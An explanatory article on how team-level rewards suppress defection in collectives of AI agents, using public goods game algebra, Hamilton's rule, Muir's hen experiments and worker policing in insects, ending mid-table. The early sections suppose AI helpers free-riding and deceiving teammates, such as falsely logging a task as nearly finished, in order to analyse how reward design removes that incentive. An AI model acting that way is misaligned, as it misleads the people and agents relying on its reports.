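# When team-level rewards suppress defection inside collectives of AI agents

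## What team reward, defection and mixing mean

A collective of AI agents is a group of AI systems that share a task or a resource, with each agent choosing its own actions. Developers can score each agent on its own results, or they can use team-level reward, which gives every member the same score based on the whole team's result. An agent rewarded only for its own results can sometimes gain by acting in ways that hurt its teammates.

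*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one leader and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The agents all ran an early version of an Anthropic language model, and each worked on its own virtual machine. They had 60 statements to prove, including the theorem itself. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and log finished work, and an automatic grader checked the proofs they submitted.

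Suppose that developers trained such a team by rewarding each helper for the statements it proved itself. A helper would then gain by grabbing the easy statements and leaving the tedious groundwork to others. This would be defection, which means acting for one's own reward at the team's expense. One form of defection is free-riding, in which a member benefits from its teammates' work while contributing little or nothing. Another is deception, in which a member benefits by sending a teammate a misleading signal, such as logging an untouched task as nearly finished to keep others from claiming it.

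Helpers in a team built to prove one theorem have no obvious private interests unless they acquire some in training. In other collectives, agents have private interests from the start because each serves a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of several users' agents sharing a compute budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. An agent's "own payoff" is then whatever its user gets from the arrangement.

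Members can also police each other, which means detecting other members' defection and blocking or punishing it. Clean Up, a simple video game used as a research test bed, includes both free-riding and policing. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) uses a version in which five players earn a point for each apple they pick. The apples regrow more slowly as a nearby river fills with pollution, and a player has to leave the orchard to clean it. A player free-rides by picking apples while others clean. Any player can fine another, which takes 4 points from the punisher and 40 from the target. These fines can make free-riding unprofitable even if each player is rewarded only for its own score. But each fine lowers the team's total by 44 points, so it benefits the team only if it changes later behavior enough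 to gain more than 44 points.

### The public goods game

Clean Up is too complicated to solve on paper. The standard simplification is the linear public goods game, here in the form that Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give it. Each of n agents has one unit and either contributes it or holds it back. The game multiplies the contributed units by k and splits the result equally among all n agents, including those that gave nothing. So each agent's payoff is:

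k × (number of contributors) / n, plus 1 if the agent held back.

The interesting cases have k between 1 and n. For example, with four agents and k = 2, each agent gets 2 if all four contribute and 1 if none does. If three contribute and one holds back, the three get 1.5 each and the free-rider gets 2.5. This is a social dilemma. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) characterizes social dilemmas as situations where selfish members do better than cooperative ones within a group, but cooperative groups do better than selfish groups.

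An agent faces the dilemma no matter how many teammates it expects to contribute. It gives up 1 by contributing and gets k/n back, so it is always better off by 1 − k/n if it holds back.

### How large the team share must be

Now change the reward. Let a fraction α of each agent's reward, the team share, come from the team's average payoff, and let the rest come from the agent's own payoff:

reward = (1 − α) × own payoff + α × team average.

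At α = 0 each agent receives only its own reward, and at α = 1 all agents receive the same team-level reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the use of this formula in OpenAI Five, a 2019 system that played the five-a-side video game Dota 2, where α was called "team spirit".

How large does α have to be before contributing pays? If an agent contributes, its own payoff changes by k/n − 1, which is a loss. The team's total payoff changes by k − 1, which is a gain, so the team average rises by (k − 1)/n. Contributing raises the agent's reward if

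(1 − α)(k/n − 1) + α(k − 1)/n > 0.

Multiplying by n and collecting the terms in α gives α(n − 1) > n − k, or

α > (n − k)/(n − 1).

With k = 2, the team share has to exceed 0.67 in a team of four, 0.93 in a team of 16 and 0.98 in a team of 64. By this measure, cooperation looks very hard to sustain in large teams, because even a small share of individual reward makes free-riding more rewarding than cooperating.

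This is partly an artifact of how α counts things. The team average spreads its weight over n members, so in a large team even a high α puts very little weight on any particular teammate. A more informative number is the weight w that an agent's reward gives to one teammate's payoff, relative to the weight on its own. A contribution costs the agent 1 − k/n and gives k/n to each of n − 1 teammates, so contributing pays if w(n − 1)k/n > 1 − k/n, which rearranges to

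w > (n − k)/((n − 1)k).

For k = 2, the required weight is 0.33 at n = 4 and 0.49 at n = 64, and it approaches 1/k, or one half, as the team grows. So an agent in a very large team has to value each teammate's payoff about half as much as its own, and the requirement barely changes beyond a few dozen members. But the weight that a given α supplies keeps falling as the team grows. The formula above implies that this weight is w = α/(n(1 − α) + α), and the last column of the table gives it for a team share of 0.9.

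| Team size n (k = 2) | α must exceed | w must exceed | w supplied by α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.93 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

A designer who tunes the team share on four agents and then deploys 64 agents with the same share therefore reintroduces the incentive to free-ride.

Game theorists have derived the same threshold in other notations. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, ask how much of the group's total payoff a designer must add to each player's own payoff before full contribution becomes an equilibrium. For the public goods game, the answer is (1 − k/n)/(k − 1), which their conversion rules turn into the α threshold above. They note that the temptation to free-ride grows with the number of players and shrinks as k rises, and that experiments with people have shown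 both effects. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share s of its own payoff and split the rest equally among the others. In their notation a pure team reward is s = 1/n, and full contribution requires s < k/n, so an agent can keep just under k times an equal share of its own payoff.

These numbers apply to the linear game. The 2023 paper by Willis and colleagues shows that similar-looking dilemmas can differ a lot in how much reward sharing cooperation requires. In some, a large group cooperates only if its members share almost all their rewards. In others, cooperation need not get harder as the group grows, if the right agents share with each other.

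The weight w also applies to deception. Suppose a lie raises the sender's payoff by g and lowers its teammates' payoffs by L in total. Lying then increases the sender's reward if g is greater than w × L. Under a pure team reward, w equals 1, so a lie increases the sender's reward only if it raises the team's total payoff. A lie that gains the sender a little and harms its teammates a lot stops being worthwhile at a much lower w than a lie that mostly moves payoff from one member to another.

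### Assortment, kinship and mixing

The threshold for w also follows from Hamilton's rule in biology, which W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Under this rule, natural selection favors a costly act of help when r × B > C, where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the recipients and r is their relatedness to the helper. In the public goods game, the net cost is 1 − k/n and the total benefit to teammates is (n − 1)k/n, so the rule becomes r > (n − k)/((n − 1)k). This is the condition on w with r in its place. Full siblings have a relatedness of 0.5, so they meet the condition in a group of any size when k = 2. First cousins, at 0.125, would need a k above 8 in a large group.

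Kinship is the usual way to get a high r, but not the only one. *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (2013) points out that when Hamilton's rule is derived from the Price equation (a general accounting identity for selection), what matters is that altruists end up among altruists, whether or not they share ancestors. The general term for this is assortment, which is how much more likely than chance an agent is to be in a group with others that behave as it does. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (Cooney, Allen and Veller, 2015) defines it as the probability that a contributor's groupmate is a contributor, minus the probability that a free-rider's groupmate is one. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, assortment is 0.4. With k = 2, that is enough for contributors to earn more than free-riders in groups of four, but not in groups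 of 64.

This is why results on hens or bees can bear on reward design. The same arithmetic applies to a population with assortment r and a team whose members put weight w on each teammate, given the same n and k. The mechanism is different, though. A team share changes what an agent gains from its own act, whereas a contributor in an assorted population still loses 1 − k/n by contributing. It does better on average because it is grouped with other contributors more often, and this matters only if something later copies or breeds the types that did well.

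The match also weakens outside the linear game. Hunting large prey may take a minimum number of hunters, with extra hunters adding little, so the value of one more hunter depends on how many have already turned up. Cooney and colleagues note that a single assortment number is not enough for such games, which require the full distribution of group compositions.

Mixing is the extent to which members are reshuffled between groups from one round or generation to the next, and it is the main thing that reduces assortment. Population geneticists often express it as a migration rate m. *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele* (2012) uses m = 1 for groups that form at random and expresses its results for lower rates as functions of relatedness, so mixing and assortment become two measures of the same thing. Cooney and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, a population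 of nests in which the next head of a nest nearly always comes from the young born there. AI populations can fall anywhere between these extremes because the designer chooses how groups form. In the simulations of Willis and colleagues, for instance, agents meet in freshly sampled groups.

Unlike assortment, a high enough team share still suppresses defection when agents are mixed. An agent that gives enough weight to its teammates' payoffs gains by contributing, even among strangers.

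### Selecting whole teams and training their members

People describe two different procedures as optimizing a team. One is selection between groups, which means running many teams, scoring each as a whole, and copying or breeding from the best ones, whatever their members did individually. The other is keeping a team and training each member on the shared reward, so that each adjusts its own behavior in response to the team's score.

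Selection between groups does not require any member to respond to an incentive. A free-rider in a winning team is copied along with its teammates. Contributors still become more common over time because teams with more of them score higher, but the speed depends heavily on assortment. In the public goods game, the average team score of contributors exceeds that of free-riders by (k − 1)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r). With k = 2 and 64 members, this difference is about 0.016 under random grouping (r = 0) and about 0.51 at an assortment of r = 0.5, more than thirty times as large. Mixing therefore slows the spread of contributors even when selection acts only on whole teams, because it makes the teams more alike and leaves little difference in score to select on.

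Selection often acts within teams too, because members that earn more than their teammates also leave more copies. This pressure opposes selection between teams. *Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) models both. When selection between groups is strong enough relative to selection within them, the population ends up close to full cooperation. Assortment can substitute for selection between groups. In one of the model's games, selection among individuals alone produces full cooperation once assortment reaches 0.8.

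When a team is trained on a shared reward, each member has to work out what its own actions contributed to a score that everyone influenced. This is called the credit assignment problem. Training this way does not require a population of rival teams.

### Defection that pays and idleness that does not

When α is 1, each member receives only the team average. Contributing then increases a member's reward at any team size, but a member that learns by trial and error still has to discover this. With k = 2, its contribution raises the team average by 1/n. If each teammate contributes with probability 1/2, their choices make that average vary with a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/(2n). This noise is slightly smaller than the effect of the member's own contribution in a team of four, but about four times as large in a team of 64.

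The agent would need roughly 4(n − 1) rounds to estimate the effect with a standard error of half the effect's size, which is 12 rounds in a team of four, about 250 in a team of 64 and about 4,000 in a team of 1,000. These figures are optimistic because real teammates also change their behavior as they learn. By contrast, an agent in the team of 64 that receives only its own payoff gets 0.97 more per round by holding back, against noise of 0.12, so it can learn to free-ride almost at once.

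A team member can therefore be idle for either of two reasons. In an incentive failure, it has learned that it gains by holding back. In a credit failure, it would gain by helping but hasn't learned this. A typical result of credit failure is the lazy agent, which ends up doing little under a shared reward because its teammates' work already earns the reward. The two failures look the same from outside, but in principle they can be distinguished by making the idle agent contribute while holding its teammates' behavior fixed. If its reward goes up on average, the problem was credit failure, and if it goes down, the agent was defecting.

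Raising the team share fixes an incentive failure but tends to make a credit failure worse. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the developers of OpenAI Five ultimately wanted a team spirit of 1 but used lower values early in training, because these gave each agent a clearer signal about its own play. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019) put one learning agent beside a scripted teammate in a two-against-two game. When the agent was rewarded each time anyone on its team won the ball, it learned no useful way to attack or defend. When it was rewarded only for winning the ball itself, it learned to defend its goal and to pass to its teammate to score. Incentives alone don't explain why the more individual reward produced the better team player.

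Other remedies do not change the team share. In their 2025 experiments, Willis and colleagues began with a single player and added the others one at a time, partly to avoid lazy agents. Counterfactual credit addresses the problem more directly by rewarding a member for the difference between the team's result with it and without it.

Studies of collectives, from caged hens to teams of language models, rarely report α, w or r, but most give enough detail to estimate three variables roughly. The first is the reward structure, which covers whose results count toward a member's reward or its chance of being copied, in what proportion, and whether teammates can fine it. The second is group size, meaning the number of members that share one result, which can be far smaller than the population. The third is mixing, specifically whether a member that exploits its group will still be in that group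 when the harm takes effect.

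## Laying hens bred by the output of the whole cage

The best-known test of selection between groups comes from poultry breeding. Egg producers usually keep several hens to a cage, where the birds peck one another, sometimes to death, and many producers trim beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began breeding hens that could share a cage with their beaks intact. He selected whole cages instead of individual birds, so the hens in a cage earned the reward, the chance to leave offspring, as a group.

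### Why the best layers can make bad cage-mates

A hen's egg count depends partly on her own genes and partly on the genes of the birds around her. *Associative Effects*, a textbook chapter on the genetics of social traits, calls these the direct and the associative effects. In a cage of n birds, a hen's total genetic contribution to output is

her direct effect on herself + (n − 1) × her effect on each cage-mate.

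A hen's own egg record shows how many eggs she lays, but not how she affects her cage-mates' laying. Suppose a hen that drives others from the feeder lays 20 extra eggs a year and causes each of her eight cage-mates to lay 5 fewer. Her record is 20 eggs above average, but her cage lays 20 fewer in total. If a breeder fills a cage with nine daughters just like her, each gains 20 eggs by bullying and loses 40 because her sisters bully her.

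When cage-mates are unrelated, breeding from the best individuals lowers the average if

Var(direct) + (n − 1) × Cov(direct, associative) < 0.

So even a mild tendency for good layers to harm their cagemates can reverse the result in a large enough cage. In the chapter's barley example from 1963, the varieties that yielded best in mixed plots yielded worse when grown alone, and the poorest in mixed plots yielded best alone. In *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak*, a 2016 ProSocial World interview, Muir recalls seeing something similar in flour beetles as a student. He selected beetles that survived on little food in a group, and got beetles that grew fast, pupated first and ate the slower pupae.

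Commercial egg breeders also couldn't tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg, so they tested hens in single cages. By Muir's account, they made little progress, because birds tested alone never had to compete.

### What Muir did and found

In *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Muir (1996) housed each sire family (hens with the same father) in its own cage and kept or rejected the family as a unit. Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of similar work in livestock. The selected line changed as follows:

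| Selected line, in shared cages | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Laying rate (eggs per hen per day) | 52% | 68% |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the gain in survival came by the third generation, while the laying rate kept rising by about four percentage points a generation. Eggs per hen housed rose by 160%, the figure popular accounts usually quote, mostly because hens lived longer. Days survived roughly doubled, while the laying rate rose by about a third.

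Muir also kept an unselected control line in one-bird cages, where no hen could peck another. Its mortality was 9.1%, so by generation 6 the selected hens survived in crowded cages about as well as unselected hens housed alone. This control doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages in the same year, so some of the early fall in mortality could reflect differences between years. Those differences probably don't explain the whole drop of 59 percentage points.

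The evidence on individual selection is less clear. In the popular version, told in ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* (2022), Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and after six generations had birds that killed one another and laid far fewer eggs. *MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) likewise describes a direct comparison from one base population, in which individual selection made survival worse. But the abstract of the 1996 paper mentions only the group-selected line and the unselected control. A companion paper on behavior, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996), compared those two stocks with a commercial strain. Because it was hard to tell which hen had laid which egg, the "individually selected" hens may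 well have been that commercial strain. If so, the two kinds of hen differed in ancestry as well as in how breeders chose them, and the contrast between them is weaker evidence than the improvement within Muir's own line.

The kind of behavior Muir bred is also unclear. In *Group-Selection for 'Goodness'*, Aarssen (2008) argues that the best cages held more submissive hens, which put up with a few dominant birds, lived on leftovers and still laid some eggs. On this reading, Muir unknowingly selected for one type of individual, and no cooperation evolved. The near-perfect plumage that Muir and his co-authors report in the selected hens counts against the idea that a few aggressive birds still ruled each cage, but it doesn't show whether the hens were cooperative or merely docile. Either way, the improvement came mainly from hens no longer harming each other, which is a more modest change than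 making sacrifices to help each other.

### How much of this was kinship?

Half-sisters have a relatedness of 0.25, so for nine of them the factor 1 + (n − 1)r from the earlier formula for team scores equals 3. Family cages made the link between a hen's genes and her cage's output about three times as strong as it would have been among strangers. If the effects add up, a breeder who keeps the same fraction of cages should make progress between 1.7 and 3 times as fast as with cages of strangers, with the higher figure applying when cage output is mostly noise. This explains much of the speed of Muir's result, but not all of it.

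Group selection can work even when group members are unrelated. The livestock review describes Michael Wade's experiments on flour beetles in randomly formed groups, where selecting whole groups shifted population size both up and down, but selecting individuals did not. *Associative Effects* also derives a positive expected response for groups of unrelated members, though it can be very small. Muir says in the interview that group selection with random groups "does not work very well" but at least does not make things worse.

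Muir and colleagues tested the effect of kinship in Japanese quail, which also fight and cannibalize each other. They bred two lines for weight at 43 days, with 16 birds to a cage, and counted any bird that died as weighing zero. One line lived in family cages, while in the other no two cagemates had the same father. For both lines, they chose parents with a standard statistical method that estimates a bird's genetic merit from its own weight and its relatives' weights.

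The family-caged line gained 1.30 g per round of selection, while the randomly caged line gained 0.13 g, with an error of ±0.40 g, so the randomly caged line may not have improved at all. In the later rounds, 6.6% of the family-caged birds died from fighting and cannibalism, compared with 8.5% of the randomly caged birds.

Family housing changed both who lived together and how far selection rewarded the group, so comparing family cages with random ones doesn't completely isolate the effect of kinship. When relatives share a cage, the statistical method automatically gives each bird some credit for its cage-mates' performance. This credit was equivalent to weighting each cage-mate's result at 0.23 of the bird's own (the quantity w in the reward-sharing formula), whereas the weight in the random cages was zero.

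The genetic estimates from the quail also show why there was so much to gain. The variance of the direct effect was 24.60, the variance of a bird's effect on one cage-mate was only 1.04, and the covariance between them was −1.2. But each bird affects 15 others, so the variance of its total contribution is

24.60 + 2 × 15 × (−1.2) + 15² × 1.04 ≈ 223,

or nine times the direct variance. A breeder who judges unrelated birds one at a time can exploit only 24.60 − 15 × 1.2 = 6.6 of this. Had the covariance been below −1.64, that number would have been negative, and breeding from the heaviest birds would have made the flock lighter.

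### Splitting selection into two terms

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates what happens between groups from what happens within them. Let p be the share of cooperators in the whole population and p_g their share in group g. Let W_g be the average number of offspring per member of group g, and W the average over everyone. For groups of equal size,

W × Δp = Cov(W_g, p_g) + average of (W_g × Δp_g).

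The first term is positive if groups with more cooperators produce more offspring, and the second is negative if cooperators produce fewer offspring than the free-riders in their group.

Suppose two groups of ten play the public goods game with k = 4, and payoffs are numbers of offspring. One group has 8 cooperators and the other has 2. In the first group, each cooperator has 4 × 8/10 = 3.2 offspring and each free-rider has 4.2, so the cooperators' share falls from 80% to 75%. In the second group, each cooperator has 0.8 and each free-rider has 1.8, so the share falls from 20% to 10%. But the first group produces 34 offspring and the second only 16. Of the 50 in total, 27.2 are cooperators, so their overall share rises from 50% to 54%.

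| Case | Between-group term | Within-group term | Cooperators afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4, groups of 8 and 2 cooperators | +0.27 | −0.16 | 54% |
| k = 4, remixed to 5 and 5 | 0 | −0.25 | 40% |
| k = 2, groups of 8 and 2 cooperators | +0.09 | −0.16 | 45% |

Remixing removes the difference between the groups and exposes more cooperators to free-riders. Lowering k to 2 shrinks the better group's advantage but leaves the within-group loss unchanged. In this game, the between-group term is (k − 1) × Var(p_g) and the within-group term is minus the average of p_g(1 − p_g). For these two groups, cooperators therefore gain only if k exceeds about 2.8.

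The gain at k = 4 is also temporary. If the two groups stay apart and keep growing by the same rule, the cooperators' overall share peaks at 59% after two generations and drops below half by the fifth, because free-riders take over the better group as well. For the gain to last, some process has to keep producing groups that differ in their share of cooperators.

### Groups that grow, split and replace one another

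In Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak's 2006 model, groups do this by splitting. There are m groups (m no longer means a migration rate), each with at most n members. A cooperator gives up c of its own payoff to give another member of its group a benefit b. Members with higher payoffs reproduce faster, and their offspring stay in the group. When a group reaches size n, usually a random member dies to make room. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, and another group, chosen at random, dies.

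Nobody scores the groups in this model. Groups of cooperators split more often simply because their members reproduce faster.

Two assumptions make the model solvable. Selection is weak, meaning payoffs change reproduction only slightly. Groups also rarely split, so a new type has nearly always taken over its group or died out before the group splits.

Now suppose that one cooperator appears in a population of free-riders. It has to take over its own group, where it is at a disadvantage, and then its group's descendants have to replace the other m − 1 groups, where they have an advantage. Under weak selection the two effects add, and selection favors the cooperator if

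(m − 1)(b − c) > (n − 1)c + b.

The left side is the advantage accumulated in replacing other groups, and the right side is the disadvantage accumulated inside the first one. Rearranging gives b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). With many groups this is close to the published condition,

b/c > 1 + n/m.

Up to 1,000 individuals can be divided into 100 groups of ten or ten groups of 100. For cooperation to spread, b/c has to exceed 1.1 in the first case and 11 in the second (13.5 without the approximation). In the public goods game with k = 2, a contributor in a group of ten loses 0.8 on balance and provides 1.8 to the others, so b/c is 2.25. In a group of 100 it is about 2.02. Cooperation therefore spreads in the many small groups but not in the few large ones, even though the game and the number of individuals are the same.

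Migration adds another term. If each group sends out an average of z migrants between one split and the next, the condition becomes

b/c > 1 + z + n/m.

One migrant per group lifetime raises the two thresholds to 2.1 and 12. The groups of ten still narrowly pass, but they fail with two migrants. With 100 groups, a single migrant raises the threshold as much as enlarging every group from 10 members to 110. Migration is so harmful because a free-rider that enters a group of cooperators may take it over, and each takeover undoes a successful split.

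In Muir's scheme, the breeder decided which hens lived in each cage and could keep migrants out. Muir told ProSocial World that because of this control, he expected group selection to work in poultry, even though most biologists doubted that it mattered in nature.

### Group selection, kin selection or the same accounting

Biologists have argued for decades about whether such results show selection between groups as a distinct process or kin selection under another name. Those who treat the two as the same argue that the Price equation and Hamilton's rule give the same answer. In the two-group example, the probability that a groupmate is a cooperator is 0.64 for a cooperator and 0.36 for a free-rider, so assortment is 0.29. Under Hamilton's rule, cooperators gain only if assortment exceeds 0.17 at k = 4 and 0.44 at k = 2. They therefore gain in the first case and lose in the second, as the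 Price equation also predicts.

Traulsen and Nowak's condition can also take this form, r × b > c, with r = m/(m + n), which is 0.91 for 100 groups of ten and 0.09 for ten groups of 100. They resisted the kin-selection interpretation, but it is consistent with the algebra.

Wilson (2017), in *Reaching a New Plateau for the Acceptance of Multilevel Selection*, quotes an assessment that most biologists now accept the equivalence, because either approach correctly computes changes in gene frequency. *Associative Effects* and *Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* also take this position.

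The best argument on the other side is that two calculations can agree on the total while describing different causes. ProSocial World argues that if both of Muir's breeding methods used cages of sisters, kinship can't explain why their results differed. The methods differed in whether a hen bred because she beat her cage-mates or because her cage did well. This is a fair point about the selection rule, although it depends on the poorly documented individual-selection line. Kinship could still have sped up progress in the group-selected line by making cages more different from one another. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, a review of the controversy, adds that separating the levels lets researchers measure the direction and strength of selection at each one, even when they don't conflict.

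But the Price equation doesn't identify causes reliably either. Suppose hens never affect each other, and one type has two offspring while the other has one. If one cage of ten holds 8 hens of the better type and another holds 2, the between-group term is +0.09, the same as in the cooperation example with k = 2, even though there is no social behavior. A group may score high because its members help each other or because they are individually good, and group scores alone can't distinguish the two. In *Beyond formal equivalence*, Martins and Nomura (2026) accordingly shift the debate from whether the mathematics matches to what each theory is for.

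The two theories should give the designer of a collective the same forecasts, but group selection draws attention to scoring whole teams and keeping them separate, while kin selection draws attention to controlling who is teamed with whom. The quail analysis implies that these partly substitute for each other. It predicted that with half-siblings in each cage, weighting every cage-mate's result at 0.2 of the bird's own would achieve nearly as much as full group selection. With unrelated birds, the weight had to be about 0.8. Muir pointed out in the interview that if all cage-mates are clones, individual selection is the same as group selection. A developer who fills each team with copies of one agent and then keeps the agents with the best individual scores is therefore selecting teams.

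Relying on assortment becomes a problem if the grouping later changes. Muir recounts that a pig-breeding company, Newsham Hybrids, used group selection and saw rapid improvements in welfare. New owners later got rid of these lines because the pigs were beaten up when mixed with ordinary ones. The pigs had evolved restraint among their own kind, but nothing like the policing that some worker insects use against nestmates that cheat.

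## Workers that police each other in bees, wasps and ants

In most bee, wasp and ant species with a distinct queen, workers can't mate but still have working ovaries. Fertilized eggs become females and unfertilized eggs become males, so an unmated worker can have sons. Laying is a form of defection, because she gains a son but uses time and food that could have gone to the colony's other brood.

Other workers often stop this by eating the eggs that fellow workers lay or, in some species, by attacking workers whose ovaries are developing. Biologists call both behaviors worker policing. Unlike Muir, who decided from outside which hens would breed, the workers that police a colony could lay eggs themselves.

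### Whose sons a worker gains by raising

The relatedness hypothesis explains policing by how closely a worker is related to the males her colony could raise. She is related by 0.5 to her own sons and by 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to that worker, which depends on how many males the queen mated with.

Two workers share a quarter of their genes through their mother. If they have the same father, they share another half, because a male has only one set of genes and passes all of it to every daughter. When m males father equal shares of the workers, two workers have the same father with probability 1/m. Their relatedness is then 1/4 + 1/(2m), and a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is

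1/8 + 1/(4m).

| Queen's mates (m) | Relatedness to another worker | To that worker's son | To the queen's son | Gain from raising the queen's son instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |

Relatedness alone therefore favors policing if the queen has more than two mates. If the mates father unequal shares of her daughters, this threshold applies to the effective number of mates, which is smaller than the actual number. For example, if one of two mates fathers 90% of the daughters, the effective number is 1.2.

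The threshold also assumes that each egg the police remove makes room for one of the queen's sons. *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Frank, 2003) gives a more general condition. If ten removed eggs make room for only eight of the queen's sons, the threshold under that condition rises from two mates to about 3.3.

By this arithmetic, a worker has no reason to refrain from laying eggs herself. Her own son is worth more to her than any other male in the colony, so she can gain both by laying eggs and by eating other workers' eggs.

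### Egg-removal experiments in honeybees

Honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males, so honeybees were a natural place to look for policing. In *Worker policing in the honeybee*, Ratnieks and Visscher (1989) showed that workers discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by other workers. Only about one honeybee male in a thousand is a worker's son.

*Enforced altruism in insect societies* (Wenseleers and Ratnieks, 2006) reports that in such tests, worker-laid eggs survived at 1.5% of the rate of queen-laid eggs after one day. Over the three days that eggs take to hatch, the figure was 2.3%.

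Policing wastes fewer of the queen's eggs than these tests suggested. Workers killed about half of her eggs in the tests, but the experimenters had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* tracked queen-laid eggs that nobody had handled. Over two days, workers removed 9.6% of those in the cells for males and 4.1% of those in the cells for workers. Within three days, the queen refilled 85% of the emptied male cells and 61% of the emptied worker cells, so workers' mistakes left under 2% of cells empty for longer than that.

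### Relatedness or colony efficiency?

Policing might also benefit workers by making the colony more productive. Under this efficiency hypothesis, workers that lay eggs do less work and can produce more male brood than the colony can raise, so other workers gain by stopping them even if the queen mated only once.

Hammond and Keller (2004), in *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects*, tested the two hypotheses on genetic data from 50 species. If relatedness were the main factor, workers should produce many of the males in species where they are more closely related to each other's sons than to the queen's. In 30 of the 43 such species, workers produced less than 10% of the males. Across all 50 species, the workers' share of males had no significant relationship with relatedness, and the trend was slightly opposite to the prediction. Hammond and Keller concluded that differences in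 how much worker reproduction harms the colony probably matter more.

The test had a decent chance of detecting a large effect of relatedness but could easily have missed a small one. It also measured whether queens or workers had produced the surviving males rather than policing, so it can't distinguish colonies that destroy workers' eggs from colonies where workers seldom lay any. *Altruism in insect societies and beyond* (Ratnieks and Wenseleers, 2008) summarizes a later analysis of more than 100 species, which did find more policing and fewer workers' sons where workers were more closely related to the queen's sons than to other workers' sons. Ratnieks and Wenseleers acknowledge that much of the variation remains unexplained, especially why many species with once-mated queens have few or no workers' sons.

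Olejarz, Allen and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution of worker policing*, report that researchers have found policing in every species studied whose queens mate with several males, and in about 20% of those whose queens mate once. They object that biologists count policing in multiply mated species as support for the relatedness hypothesis, but explain policing in singly mated species by efficiency instead of counting it against the hypothesis. Comparisons within a species would be a cleaner test, but they are scarce. One study of the saxon wasp found more policing in colonies whose queen had mated several times, but it covered only nine colonies, and a later study did not reproduce the result.

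Olejarz and colleagues also modeled how a gene for policing spreads, without using relatedness at all. Let P be the queen's share of the males and R the colony's output of young queens and males. For a mutation that slightly increases policing, their result can be written as

(m − 2) × ΔP + 2(2 + m + mP) × ΔR/R > 0,

where ΔP is the change in the queen's share and ΔR/R is the proportional change in output. The first term is the relatedness hypothesis, with its threshold at two mates, and the second is the efficiency hypothesis.

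The formula shows how they trade off. Suppose the queen already produces nearly all the males, and extra policing raises her share by one percentage point. If she mated once, policing spreads only when it also raises output by more than 0.125%. With two mates, any increase in output is enough, and with ten, policing spreads even if output falls by up to 0.18%.

They conclude that tiny changes in efficiency can overturn the relatedness argument. In one of their examples with once-mated queens, policing spreads if it raises output by about 0.3%. But this example assumes that the queen already produces 99% of the males when only half the workers police, so relatedness can have little further effect. If she produced only 75% at that point, policing would have to raise output by nearly 7% to spread in the same model, assuming output rises in proportion to the number of police.

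The model can also produce reversals, such as policing that spreads when queens mate once but not when they mate twice. These occur when output peaks or dips at an intermediate number of police. I would give them little weight, because Davies and Gardner (2018), in *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies*, found that similar reversals in a related model of worker sterility disappeared once mutations could have partial effects.

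 The dispute will be hard to settle without better measurements of how much policing changes a colony's output, and few exist.

### Why few workers even try to lay

Policing may also affect how many workers lay in the first place. Ratnieks and Wenseleers calculate how many would lay if nobody policed. A laying worker replaces an average male with her own son but stops working, which costs the colony some of its young queens and males. In a large colony where workers are related by r, these effects balance when the proportion of workers laying is

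(1 − r)/(1 + r).

Relatedness encourages workers not to lay eggs, but on its own it would still leave 14% of them laying in a colony whose queen mated once, 33% if she had two mates and 54% if she had ten. Relatedness among honeybee workers is 0.3, so about half of them would lay. In honeybee colonies with a queen, fewer than one worker in a thousand lays eggs.

Wenseleers and Ratnieks compared ten species for which they could measure both policing and laying. They defined the effectiveness of policing as the reduction in the survival of worker-laid eggs relative to queen-laid eggs, and counted workers with active ovaries as layers. These are six of the ten:

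| Species | Relatedness among workers | Effectiveness of policing | Workers laying, queen present | Workers laying, no queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 0.30 | 98.4% | 0.07% | 36.4% |
| Common wasp | 0.51 | 100% | 1.0% | 29.7% |
| European hornet | 0.68 | 98.0% | 2.8% | 11.6% |
| Saxon wasp | 0.62 | 87.5% | 11.9% | 12.1% |
| *Vespula rufa* (a wasp) | 0.58 | 72.3% | 9.2% | 20.0% |
| *Polistes chinensis* (a paper wasp) | 0.75 | 41.4% | 32.0% | 26.0% |

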